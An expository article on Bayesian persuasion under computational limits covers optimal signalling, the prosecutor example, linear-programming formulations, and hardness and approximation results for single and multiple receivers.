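# Persuasion under computational limits: the cost of optimal signalling and receivers with bounded reasoning

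## Senders, receivers and the cost of computation

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party influences another's decision by choosing what information to reveal. The informed party, the sender, wants the receiver to take a particular action. The receiver chooses the action and is affected by the outcome. The sender pays no bribes and cannot falsify results, so it can influence the receiver only by changing the receiver's beliefs. Examples of senders include prosecutors deciding which forensic tests to order and schools deciding how coarsely to grade.

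In the standard model of persuasion, the receiver knows how the sender selects information, works out exactly what each message implies and picks the best action, all without effort. The sender finds the best way of revealing information just as easily. Researchers who study persuasion under computational limits drop these assumptions and treat each step as a calculation that takes time, sometimes too much to be practical.

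### The model

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the model that most later work builds on. The state $\omega$ is the unknown fact that matters to the decision, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The sender and receiver share a prior $\mu_0$, the probabilities they give to the possible states before any signal. If the receiver takes action $a$ in state $\omega$, the receiver's payoff is $u(a,\omega)$ and the sender's is $v(a,\omega)$.

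Before the state is settled, the sender announces a signalling scheme: a rule $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ that gives the probability of each signal $s$ in each state. Nature then draws the state, the scheme produces a signal, and the receiver sees the signal and acts. Signals have no meaning of their own. The receiver interprets them through the announced scheme, with Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_s(\omega)=\frac{\pi(s\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\pi(s\mid\omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}$$

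The result, $\mu_s$, is the posterior, which gives the probability of each state after signal $s$. The receiver then plays a best response, an action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior, and breaks ties in the sender's favour.

The announcement binds the sender, who cannot change or hide the signal once it exists. This is a strong assumption. Without it, the sender would look at the state and send whichever message served them best, the receiver would expect this, and the situation would be closer to what economists call cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption by citing cases where law or custom imposes commitment. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider only trials that the researchers registered before enrolling anyone. In the 2017 survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, Dughmi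 adds that a company running an automated scheme could publish the source code and let users audit it.

Neither remedy is complete. Azar (2026) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* that a sender who sees the signal before delivery can withhold unfavourable draws, even if every signal delivered is genuine. The model is still useful where commitment fails, because its solution is an upper bound on the sender's gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game.

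### Bayes plausibility and the prosecutor

A sender cannot push a rational receiver's beliefs in one direction on average. Multiply each posterior by the probability of its signal, add up, and the denominators in Bayes' rule cancel:

$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\mu_s(\omega)=\sum_s \pi(s\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega)$$

The posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and show that Bayes' rule imposes no other. If posteriors $\mu_s$ with weights $\tau(\mu_s)$ average to the prior $\mu_0$, the scheme $\pi(s\mid\omega)=\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau(\mu_s)/\mu_0(\omega)$ produces exactly those posteriors. So the sender only has to choose a set of posteriors and weights that satisfies this condition.

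In their main example, a prosecutor and a judge both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor reveals nothing, and convicts 30% of defendants if the prosecutor reveals everything.

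The best scheme lies in between. The investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant, and for an innocent one with probability 3/7. The probability of a "guilty" report is then $0.3+0.7\times 3/7=0.6$. Half of these reports concern guilty defendants, so the posterior is exactly 0.5 and the judge convicts under the tie-breaking rule. Only innocent defendants receive the report "innocent". The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

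Bayes plausibility also shows why the prosecutor cannot do better. Suppose the judge convicts with probability $p$. She convicts only at posteriors of at least 0.5, so these contribute at least $0.5p$ to the average posterior, which must equal 0.3. Hence $p\le 0.6$. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She would be right 70% of the time if she acquitted everybody, and she is right equally often under the prosecutor's scheme, where she correctly convicts the 30% who are guilty and correctly acquits another 40%.

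In general, the sender's best payoff can be found by graphing the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's posterior $\mu$. The most the sender can get is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. For the prosecutor, the graph is a step, 0 below a posterior of 0.5 and 1 from there on. The curve is the line $2\mu$ up to 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The sender should reveal nothing if the graph is concave and everything if it is convex. With more than three states the curve has to be calculated, since, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note, it is easy to draw only with two or three.

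### Why recommendations are enough

A scheme can use any number of signals, but with a fully rational receiver it needs at most one per action. The argument is close to the revelation principle of mechanism design. In any scheme, the sender can replace all the signals that lead the receiver to choose some action $a$ with a single signal, "do $a$". The posterior after this merged signal is a weighted average of the old posteriors. Since $a$ was a best response to each of them, and expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, $a$ is also a best response to the average. The receiver therefore still chooses $a$, and both parties get the same payoffs as before. The argument relies on the receiver updating and optimising exactly, so it can fail for receivers who choose imperfectly or update wrongly.

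The sender can therefore search over recommendations alone. Let $\pi(a\mid\omega)$ be the probability of recommending $a$ in state $\omega$. The best scheme solves this linear program:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\omega)\,v(a,\omega)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,\bigl[u(a,\omega)-u(a',\omega)\bigr]\ge 0\quad\text{for all } a,a'$$

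$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid\omega)=1\ \text{ for every }\omega,\qquad \pi(a\mid\omega)\ge 0$$

The obedience constraints in the middle line require that a receiver told "do $a$" cannot gain by switching to any other action $a'$. A scheme that meets all of them is persuasive, meaning that a receiver with correct beliefs has no reason to disobey it.

Let $x$ be the prosecutor's chance of recommending conviction for a guilty defendant and $y$ the chance for an innocent one. The prosecutor maximizes $0.3x+0.7y$. Obeying "convict" requires $0.3x\ge 0.7y$, and obeying "acquit" requires $0.7(1-y)\ge 0.3(1-x)$. Raising $x$ increases the objective and loosens both constraints, so the prosecutor sets $x=1$, and the "convict" constraint then caps $y$ at 3/7.

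Standard algorithms solve linear programs efficiently, but this one can be too large to solve in practice. It has one variable for every pair of state and action, and Dughmi warns that solving it is impractical unless the prior covers few states and is written out in full. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, explain how quickly the number of states grows. If an investor chooses among $n$ stocks and each stock is one of $m$ types, a state is a complete list of types, and there are $m^n$ of them. Thirty stocks that are each either good or bad give over a billion states and about 32 billion variables.

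### Measures of computational difficulty

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length $n$ of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never needs more than $Cn^k$ steps, for some constants $C$ and $k$. For example, a linear program that is written out in full can be solved in polynomial time. Because this standard only measures scaling, a polynomial-time algorithm with a large constant or a high power can be useless in practice, while an exponential one may be quick on small inputs, as Liu (2026) observes in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. Hardness here refers to the worst case, so a problem counts as hard if no single polynomial-time algorithm handles every instance, even if most instances are easy.

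NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking one group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and this one is NP-hard when the size of the group is part of the input. Whether NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes they do not.

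Counting the solutions to a problem can be harder than finding one. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, such as counting the ways to set the true-or-false variables of a logical formula so that the formula is true. Counting the solutions also shows whether any exist, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as the problems in NP.

PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In one such problem, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, the first trying to make it true and the second trying to make it false. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. An algorithm can explore the game one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory, but the number of lines grows exponentially with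 the number of variables.

When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, the sender may settle for something close to it. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) gets within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, in polynomial time for each fixed $\varepsilon$. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) runs in time that is also polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. A QPTAS takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$. Dughmi and Xu have an FPTAS for persuasion that uses random samples of the state. The sender loses at most $\varepsilon$ in payoff, provided the receiver will follow advice that is up to $\varepsilon$ short of the best. Such algorithms do not always exist. Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, show that when the receiver's action is a path through a network, it can be NP-hard for the sender to secure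 even a fixed fraction of the best payoff.

Nearly all results of this kind rule out a fast algorithm only if some conjecture holds, most commonly P ≠ NP. Some bounds need a stronger assumption, such as the planted clique assumption that no fast algorithm can find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph, even when the group is large enough to find in principle.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a hardness assumption that turned out to be false. It states that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from clauses of three variables (or their negations) can be made true, takes at least $2^{cn}$ time for some constant $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently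 did the same with an algorithm that also counts the solutions.

Every theorem of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, then this problem is slow to solve" remains valid, but its premise is now known to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the conclusions may still be true. These theorems no longer prove them, but results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. The refutation has no practical effect for now, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that a computer could store.

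### Designing, inferring and choosing

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume no computational limits on the sender, who designs the signalling scheme, or on the receiver, who infers a posterior from the signal and chooses an action based on it. Any one of these three calculations can be hard even when the other two are easy.

The sender has to design the signalling scheme, and the linear program above shows how much computation that can take. Dughmi and Xu prove that when the payoffs of different actions are independent but follow different distributions, even computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard. The receiver's task may be trivial in the same situation, because if she trusts the recommendation, she only has to follow it.

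Inference can also be hard, though less obviously. Bayes' rule is one line of arithmetic, but it requires the probabilities $\pi(s\mid\omega)$. A receiver can know exactly how a signal is generated without knowing those probabilities. Suppose the judge gets the source code of a forensic test that picks a random setting of some variables. If the defendant is guilty, the test prints "match" when the setting satisfies a formula $F$. If the defendant is innocent, it prints "match" when the setting satisfies another formula $G$. After a "match", the judge should convict only if 0.3 times the number of settings that satisfy $F$ is at least 0.7 times the number that satisfy $G$, so she has to compare two enormous counts.

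Liu uses constructions of this sort to prove a general result. If no single action in a decision problem is best in every state, then no polynomial-time procedure finds the best response to every signal of every scheme, unless there is also a fast way to tell whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables satisfy it. This holds even for schemes with only two possible signals. Approximation does not help a receiver who wants a guarantee after each signal. Assuming P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic procedure can guarantee her more than a fixed action that ignores the signal.

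The receiver can avoid this difficulty if there are few possible signals and she needs only a result that is, with high probability, good on average. She can run the signalling program many times for each state, tabulate the signals, and respond to the observed frequencies. The difficulty also concerns the worst case, and many real signals are easy to interpret, such as the result of a test with a known error rate.

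A judge with two verdicts can easily choose between them, but a courier planning a tour of many cities faces a harder problem. Even if a traffic report gives every travel time exactly, finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. Large sets of actions also make the sender's problem harder, because the linear program contains an obedience constraint for every pair of actions.

Two other lines of research start with a limited receiver. In complexity theory, a polynomial-time referee decides between the claims of two far more powerful provers, and can settle questions much harder than it could solve alone. In AI debate, a proposed way of supervising capable AI systems, a person or a weaker model judges between two systems that argue opposite sides. Commitment works differently in these settings than in Bayesian persuasion, where the sender is bound by an announced rule and the receiver is free to respond.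 Here the referee follows a rule fixed in advance, and the provers can say whatever they like.

| Receiver | Knows | Can compute | Commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded Bayesian | The prior, the payoffs, the sender's scheme and the signal | Any posterior and any best response, at no cost | Nothing; picks a best response after the signal |
| Polynomial-time referee | The question, the rules of the game and the messages the provers send | Whatever takes polynomial time, usually with the help of random coin flips | A fixed procedure for questioning the provers and naming a winner |
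| Human judge | The question, the debaters' arguments and some background knowledge | What a person can read and check in the time available | Instructions for judging, which no mechanism enforces exactly |

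## Computing the best signalling scheme for one receiver

The difficulty of finding the best signalling scheme depends heavily on how the prior is described. If the input lists every state, the linear program over recommendations is easy to solve. But if each of $n$ actions independently has one of $m$ types, like the investor's stocks in the previous section, $n$ small tables of probabilities describe the prior over all $m^n$ states. The linear program is then too large to write out in time polynomial in the size of the input.

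The sender may not need to compute the full scheme, because it only has to signal in the one state that occurs. Dughmi and Xu therefore look for a procedure that takes the realised state and draws a recommendation for it with the right probabilities. They study actions with identical distributions, independent actions with different distributions, and arbitrary priors that the sender can only sample.

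### Identically distributed actions

In one of their examples, an adviser recommends one of two stocks to an investor. Each stock is independently low, moderate or high, with equal probability. The investor cares about short-term returns, which are 0 for a low stock, $1+\varepsilon$ for a moderate one and 2 for a high one, for some small $\varepsilon>0$. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others. If the adviser reveals both types, the investor buys a moderate stock only when at least one stock is moderate and neither is high, which happens in three of the nine cases. The adviser's expected payoff is then 1/3, the same as from revealing nothing.

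The best scheme recommends the moderate stock if exactly one is moderate, and otherwise picks a stock at random. The investor then buys a moderate stock whenever one exists, which happens in five cases out of nine. She follows the recommendation because the recommended stock has a slightly higher expected short-term return, $1+5\varepsilon/9$ compared with $1+\varepsilon/9$ for the other.

The two stocks are interchangeable before the adviser looks at them, and this symmetry makes the problem tractable. Relabelling the actions in any optimal scheme gives another optimal scheme, because the prior is symmetric across actions. A sender who picks one of the $n!$ relabellings at random still has an optimal, persuasive scheme, because payoffs and obedience constraints are linear. This averaged scheme recommends every action equally often and treats all unrecommended actions alike.

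Two short vectors now capture everything relevant. Let $x_j$ be the probability that the scheme recommends action 1 and action 1 has type $j$. Let $y_j$ be the probability that it recommends action 1 and action 2 has type $j$. If type $j$ has prior probability $q_j$ and pays the sender $\xi_j$ and the receiver $\rho_j$, the sender's problem includes these conditions:

$$\text{maximise } n\sum_j \xi_j x_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\rho_j x_j\ge\sum_j\rho_j y_j,\quad x+(n-1)y=q,\quad \sum_j x_j=\tfrac1n,\quad x,y\ge 0$$

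The program has $2m$ variables instead of $nm^n$. One condition is still missing, because some vectors satisfy these constraints even though no scheme produces them. In the two-stock example, the program would recommend each stock whenever that stock is moderate, which is impossible when both are moderate.

The missing condition comes from auction theory. If each action is a bidder, and recommending an action means awarding that bidder the auction's single item, then $x_j/q_j$ is the probability that a bidder of type $j$ wins. Border's theorem characterises the winning probabilities that an auction can achieve, and known algorithms test its condition quickly. Dughmi and Xu use these algorithms to compute and run an exactly optimal scheme in time polynomial in $n$ and $m$.

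They also give a simpler scheme that ignores the missing condition. The sender solves the small program above and labels each action independently, marking an action of type $j$ HIGH with probability $x_j/q_j$ and LOW otherwise. Each action is HIGH with probability $1/n$, and the receiver prefers a HIGH action to a LOW one. At least one action is HIGH with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which always exceeds $1-1/e$, about 0.63. When this happens, the sender's average payoff equals the value of the small program, which is at least the true optimum. So if payoffs are nonnegative, the sender gets at least 63% of the best payoff. In the stock example, the adviser gets $3/4\times 2/3=1/2$, or 90% of the optimal 5/9.

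Since the labels are independent, $n$ senders who each see one action could run this scheme without coordinating. Mirzavand Boroujeni, Iyer and Cooper (2025), in *Decentralized Signaling Mechanisms*, prove the same kind of bound for an operator who wants a customer to enter one of $K$ independent service locations. Uncoordinated signals bring in at least $1-(1-1/K)^K$ times as many customers as the best centralised scheme.

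### Independent actions that differ

The symmetry argument fails when each action has its own distribution. To prove that this case is #P-hard, Dughmi and Xu start from a known #P-hard problem, which is to compute the average absolute value of the sum of $n$ given numbers over all $2^n$ choices of their signs. They encode it in a persuasion problem with $n$ risky actions, on which the two parties' interests are exactly opposed, and one safe action that gives the sender utility $\varepsilon$ and the receiver zero. The encoding works only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so the theorem concerns exact optimisation and has little bearing on a sender who can accept a small loss.

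The theorem also leaves open whether a sender could follow the optimal scheme without knowing the expected utility it yields. In Myerson's optimal auction, for example, the auctioneer picks the winner from the bids without having to compute the expected revenue. Dughmi and Xu pose the question for persuasion as an open problem.

For some of these cases, *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that gets within a factor of $1-1/e-\varepsilon$ of the optimum, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. The guarantee applies when every signal must leave the receiver with at least the payoff of her best action under the prior, for example because she has an outside option worth that much. The paper also extends the exact algorithm beyond identical independent actions to many other symmetric priors, such as a known set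 of products in random order.

### A prior known only through samples

A sender may have no formula for the prior, only a simulator or a large file of past cases. Dughmi and Xu's sampling algorithm, mentioned in the previous section, handles this case. The sender observes the true state, draws $K-1$ other states from the prior and shuffles the true one among them. She then solves the linear program as if these $K$ states were the whole prior, allowing each recommendation to fall short of the receiver's best action by up to $\varepsilon$, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Finally, she sends the recommendation that the solution assigns to the true state.

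This works because the true state is itself a draw from the prior, so it is equally likely to be any of the $K$ entries. A scheme that is nearly persuasive on every such sample is therefore nearly persuasive under the prior, and the receiver never has to see the sample. The sender comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum if

$$K\ge\frac{256\,n^2}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{4n}{\varepsilon}$$

For ten actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 1.5 billion samples, each adding ten variables to the program. That many is certainly enough, but far fewer may do. The method also applies to independent actions that differ, since the sender can draw samples from their tables. She can therefore get close to the optimum despite the #P-hardness, as long as the receiver tolerates slightly imperfect advice.

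That tolerance is unavoidable. Dughmi and Xu prove that no algorithm with a bounded number of samples can be both exactly persuasive and near-optimal for every prior, even with two actions and two states. The obstacle is missing information, so faster computers would not help. An exact optimum can also be fragile. Under the prosecutor's scheme from the previous section, if 29.9% of defendants are guilty instead of 30%, the judge's posterior after a "guilty" report is about 0.499 and she acquits everyone.

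### Fewer signals than actions

Some changes to the model, such as a cap on the number of signals, make the problem hard even when the input lists every state. A certifier with only a few grades faces such a cap. The sender must then choose which actions the scheme will ever recommend, and cannot use the linear program to make that choice. Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, prove that with a cap of $M$ signals it is NP-hard to achieve any constant fraction of the best payoff.

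The proof turns a graph into a signalling problem. Each vertex becomes a possible signal, and each group of $r+1$ mutually connected vertices becomes a state. The sender assigns weights to the vertices, with a total of at most 1 in each group, and only $M-1$ vertices may have positive weight. If the graph has $M-1$ vertices with no connections among them, each can have weight 1, for a total of $M-1$. If every set of unconnected vertices is very small, the total is less than $(M-1)/r$. A fast algorithm that came within a factor of $1/r$ of the optimum could therefore tell these two kinds of graph apart, which is NP-hard.

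The cap itself can also cut the sender's payoff to a fraction of order $M/n$ when there are $n$ states, but the loss depends heavily on the application. Dughmi and colleagues consider a mediator who tells a seller something about a buyer's valuation before the seller sets a price. The seller's revenue is highest when the mediator divides buyers into consecutive bands by valuation, and a simple algorithm finds the best bands. To secure all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total gains from trade, the mediator needs only about $\log n\cdot\log(1/\varepsilon)$ signals. Gradwohl and colleagues guarantee at least 0.375 of the optimum with two signals when actions are independent and the condition given earlier holds.

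### A receiver of unknown type

The sender may also be unsure of the receiver's payoffs. If the receiver has one of several types and the sender knows only their probabilities, it is again NP-hard to achieve any constant fraction of the best payoff. One source of the difficulty is that the same signal can lead one type to buy and another to decline, so the sender has to consider how every type will respond at once. With two actions and twenty types, there are more than a million possible combinations of responses.

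Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, remove the difficulty by letting the receiver speak first. The sender publishes a menu with one signalling scheme $\pi^k$ for each type $k$, the receiver reports a type, and only then does the sender observe the state and signal under the chosen scheme. The menu has to deter a receiver of type $k$ from reporting some other type $k'$ and then ignoring the advice:

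$$\sum_{a,\omega}\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi^k(a\mid\omega)\,u^k(a,\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_a\max_{a'}\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi^{k'}(a\mid\omega)\,u^k(a',\omega)$$

The maximum is not linear, but replacing each one with an extra variable turns the whole problem into a linear program of polynomial size. The sender cannot lose by offering a menu, because she could offer every type the same scheme. The burden moves to the receiver, who must now know her type and work out what each scheme on the menu is worth to her.

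The receiver may also have her own source of information, such as a review site, whose workings the sender does not know. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender who faces such a receiver repeatedly and sees only which of two actions the receiver takes. The private source can divide the receiver's possible beliefs into exponentially many regions, but there is at most one boundary per private signal, so the sender can learn what she needs in polynomially many rounds. The paper's algorithm still takes exponential time to turn that knowledge into a good scheme.

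### Persuasion without commitment

In cheap talk, the sender cannot commit to a strategy, so the sender's and receiver's strategies must form an equilibrium, in which neither gains by deviating. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The problem is to find the equilibrium that is best for the sender.

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, illustrate what commitment is worth with two equally likely states and these payoffs:

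| Payoff | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, state 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Sender, state 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Receiver, state 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| Receiver, state 1 | −5 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

With commitment, the sender's best scheme leads the receiver to assign state 1 a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. The receiver plays $a_2$ in the first case and $a_3$ in the second, and the sender gets 1 on average. Without commitment, this scheme is not an equilibrium, because in state 0 the sender would always send the signal that leads to $a_2$. There is an equilibrium with the same two posteriors, but the receiver must mix equally between $a_1$ and $a_2$ after one signal and between $a_3$ and $a_4$ after the other. Each signal then gives the sender 1/2 in either state, and no equilibrium gives her more.

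Two restrictions make the problem hard. In each state the sender may use only signals that are optimal for her there, and she can deviate only to signals that the equilibrium already uses. Babichenko and colleagues note that linear programming could handle either restriction alone. Together they make it NP-hard to approximate the sender's best equilibrium payoff to within a certain constant, and NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) even to decide whether she can do better than babbling. The constant in their proof is 1/113,792 of the payoff range, so the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm with an error of 1%. The problem is easy when there are only two actions or the number of states is fixed.

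Enforceable payments can replace commitment. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) considers a sender who can say anything but can promise payments that depend on the receiver's action and the state, which both parties can verify afterwards. A refund for a defective product is an example. Finding the best fixed payment scheme is NP-hard even with two actions. But the sender can also commit publicly to a lottery over payment schemes and privately observe which one it selects. Finding the best lottery takes polynomial time. If the promised payments are destroyed rather than handed to the receiver, the best lottery gives the sender exactly the payoff of ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

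### Schemes simple enough to audit

A commitment is credible only if somebody can check it, and optimal schemes are often awkward to check. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Information Design*, give the example of a school that reports grades to employers. Students' averages are uniform between 0 and 100. The school's payoff from a student is 1 if the student's expected average, given the grade, is at least 80, 0.9 if it is between 40 and 80, and 0 if it is lower. The best scheme gives an A to everyone above 77.5 or below 2.5, which brings the average of the A students down to exactly 80. Everyone else gets a B. The school earns 0.925, against 0.9 if it reveals nothing. A plain cut-off at 80 would earn 0.92, only 0.005 less than the best scheme.

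Chen and colleagues call a scheme explainable if it cuts the range of states into consecutive intervals and reports which interval the state is in. They assume that the sender's payoff depends only on the mean of the receiver's posterior. The best explainable scheme always achieves at least half the payoff of the best unrestricted scheme with the same number of signals, and in some cases barely more than half. It achieves the full optimum if the payoff is a convex, concave or S-shaped function of the mean. For states with $m$ dimensions and schemes that cut the space into convex pieces, the guaranteed fraction falls to $1/(m+1)$. If the pieces must be rectangles, the sender may get nothing.

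Finding the best explainable scheme exactly is NP-hard, even in one dimension with a uniform prior. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. One version of the proof gives the sender a payoff unlike those in most grading problems. The payoff is 1 at a few isolated posterior means and 0 everywhere else, and the gaps between some of these points shrink exponentially as the list grows.

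Half the optimum is much easier to reach. An optimal unrestricted scheme divides the line into intervals and uses at most two signals in each. For each interval, the algorithm takes the more valuable signal and replaces it with a subinterval that has the same mean and lies at one end of the interval. This subinterval is at least as probable as the signal it replaces, so the new scheme keeps at least half the payoff. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the sender's payoff function consists of $N$ pieces with slopes of at most $L$. Its guarantee of half the optimum minus $\varepsilon$ requires the number of permitted signals to be at least of order $NL/\varepsilon$.

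### From worst-case hardness to weak persuaders

The hardness theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem. Many real problems are small, so the theorems do not show that senders persuade poorly in practice. A sender with ten actions, three signals and a short list of states can solve one linear program for each of the 120 possible sets of three actions. With two actions and three receiver types, there are only eight patterns of response. The hardness results for capped signals and unknown types apply when the number of signals or types grows with the problem, as it might for a platform with millions of varied customers. Even then, typical instances may be easy. The problem is harder when the action is itself a combination, such as the network paths that Fujii and Sakaue study, or when one signal has to serve several receivers.

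Simple schemes cannot always replace optimal ones, though. The HIGH and LOW labels work well because the receiver picks one action and can ignore the rest. In *Persuasion by Parts*, Jia, Wang and Xu (2026) consider a receiver whose payoff from acting is a sum of independent parts, such as a board that approves a product launch if the expected total profit across regions is high enough. A separate source reports on each part without seeing the other parts. Suppose there are two parts, each worth 1 or −2 with equal probability, and the receiver acts if the expected sum is at least 0. A sender who sees both parts can get her to act with probability 3/4, while separate reports achieve at most 3/5.

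The gap can be much wider. If a fully informed sender succeeds with probability $q$, separate reports always succeed with probability at least $q^2/144$, but in some cases barely more than $q^2$. A 10% chance of success can therefore shrink to about 1%. If the parts are correlated, separate reports may achieve almost nothing even when joint persuasion works half the time. These losses come from the lack of coordination rather than computational difficulty, since Jia and colleagues can construct schemes that meet their guarantee in polynomial time when the input lists each part's distribution.

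When the sender loses, the receiver may gain or may be no better off. In the two-stock example, the adviser gets a tenth less than the optimal payoff by using the simple labels, but the small program has several solutions that are equally good for the adviser. In one, the adviser labels every moderate stock HIGH, along with half of the high ones and none of the low ones, and the investor's expected short-term return rises from about 1 to about 7/6. In another, the adviser labels every moderate stock HIGH, along with a quarter of the high ones and a quarter of the low ones, and the investor's return stays at about 1.

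## One public signal for several receivers

A sender who faces several receivers can send each one a private signal tailored to that receiver, or send one public signal to all of them. A public signal gives every receiver the same posterior, so the sender cannot make one more confident without also changing the others' beliefs, and a posterior that persuades one receiver may fail to persuade another.

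The argument that a scheme needs only one signal per action also becomes less useful. The sender can merge two public signals only if each receiver takes the same action after either one, so a scheme may need a signal for every combination of actions. With thirty receivers and two actions each, there are over a billion combinations.

### Private letters and public letters

Dughmi's 2017 survey illustrates the difference with a letter of recommendation. A student applies for two fellowships, and the adviser wants the student to win at least one. The student is excellent with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise. Each programme gains 1 by funding an excellent student and loses 1 by funding a weak one, so it funds the student if the probability of excellence is at least 1/2.

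If both programmes read the same letter, they make the same decision, and the adviser does no better than with one programme. Under the best public scheme, the adviser writes a strong letter for every excellent student and for half of the weak ones. The student then wins both fellowships with probability 2/3 and otherwise wins neither.

With private letters, the adviser can guarantee an award. An excellent student gets two strong letters. For a weak student, the adviser tosses a coin to decide which programme gets a strong letter and which gets a poor one. For each programme, the probability that the student is excellent and the programme gets a strong letter is 1/3. The probability that the student is weak and the programme gets a strong letter is $2/3\times 1/2=1/3$. A programme that reads a strong letter therefore believes the student is excellent with probability exactly 1/2, so it makes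 the award.

The scheme fails if the programmes compare letters. Two strong letters prove that the student is excellent and one proves that the student is not, so the student wins with probability only 1/3. The benefit also depends on the adviser's goal. Neither programme can be persuaded more than 2/3 of the time, so an adviser who wanted as many awards as possible would gain nothing from private letters.

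A public signal can also help the receivers coordinate. Dughmi (2018), in *On the Hardness of Signaling*, gives a version of the prisoners' dilemma in which the reward for cooperation depends on a number $\theta$, uniform between −3 and 3. The players cooperate if the expected value of $\theta$, given what they know, is at least 1. If they learn nothing they always defect, and if they learn $\theta$ exactly they cooperate a third of the time. Now suppose a public signal reveals only whether $\theta$ exceeds −1. When $\theta$ exceeds −1, its expected value is 1, so the players cooperate two thirds of the time, and both have higher expected payoffs than in the other two cases.

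A single rational receiver never loses by getting more information, but several receivers can, because each one's information changes how the others behave. A sender who wants only to benefit the receivers therefore cannot assume that full disclosure is best.

### Zero-sum games

Dughmi studies how hard it is to compute the sender's best signal in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The state determines the payoffs, both players see the same signal, and the sender wants to maximise the first player's payoff in equilibrium. He chose these games because their equilibria are easy to compute and all give the same payoffs, so any difficulty in the sender's problem must come from designing the signal.

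The sender's task would be much simpler with private signals, because it could tell the first player as much as possible and the second as little as possible. A public signal that helps one player also informs the opponent.

Dughmi's proof uses a game on a graph with $n$ nodes. Nature picks a node $\theta$, an attacker picks a node $a$ and a defender picks a node $d$. The attacker gets 1 if $a$ and $\theta$ are connected, but loses $\rho$ if the defender picked $\theta$ and another $\rho$ if the defender picked $a$. Let $B_{a\theta}$ be 1 for connected nodes and 0 otherwise, and let $x_a$ be the probability that the attacker picks $a$. After a public signal with posterior $\mu$, the attacker's equilibrium payoff is

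$$\mathrm{val}(\mu)=\max_x\Bigl[\sum_{a,\theta}x_a B_{a\theta}\,\mu_\theta-\rho\max_d\,(x_d+\mu_d)\Bigr]$$

The first term is large when the posterior covers a tightly connected group of nodes. The second penalizes a posterior concentrated on a few nodes, because the defender can then guess well. The sender therefore wants to divide the graph into groups that are large and well connected.

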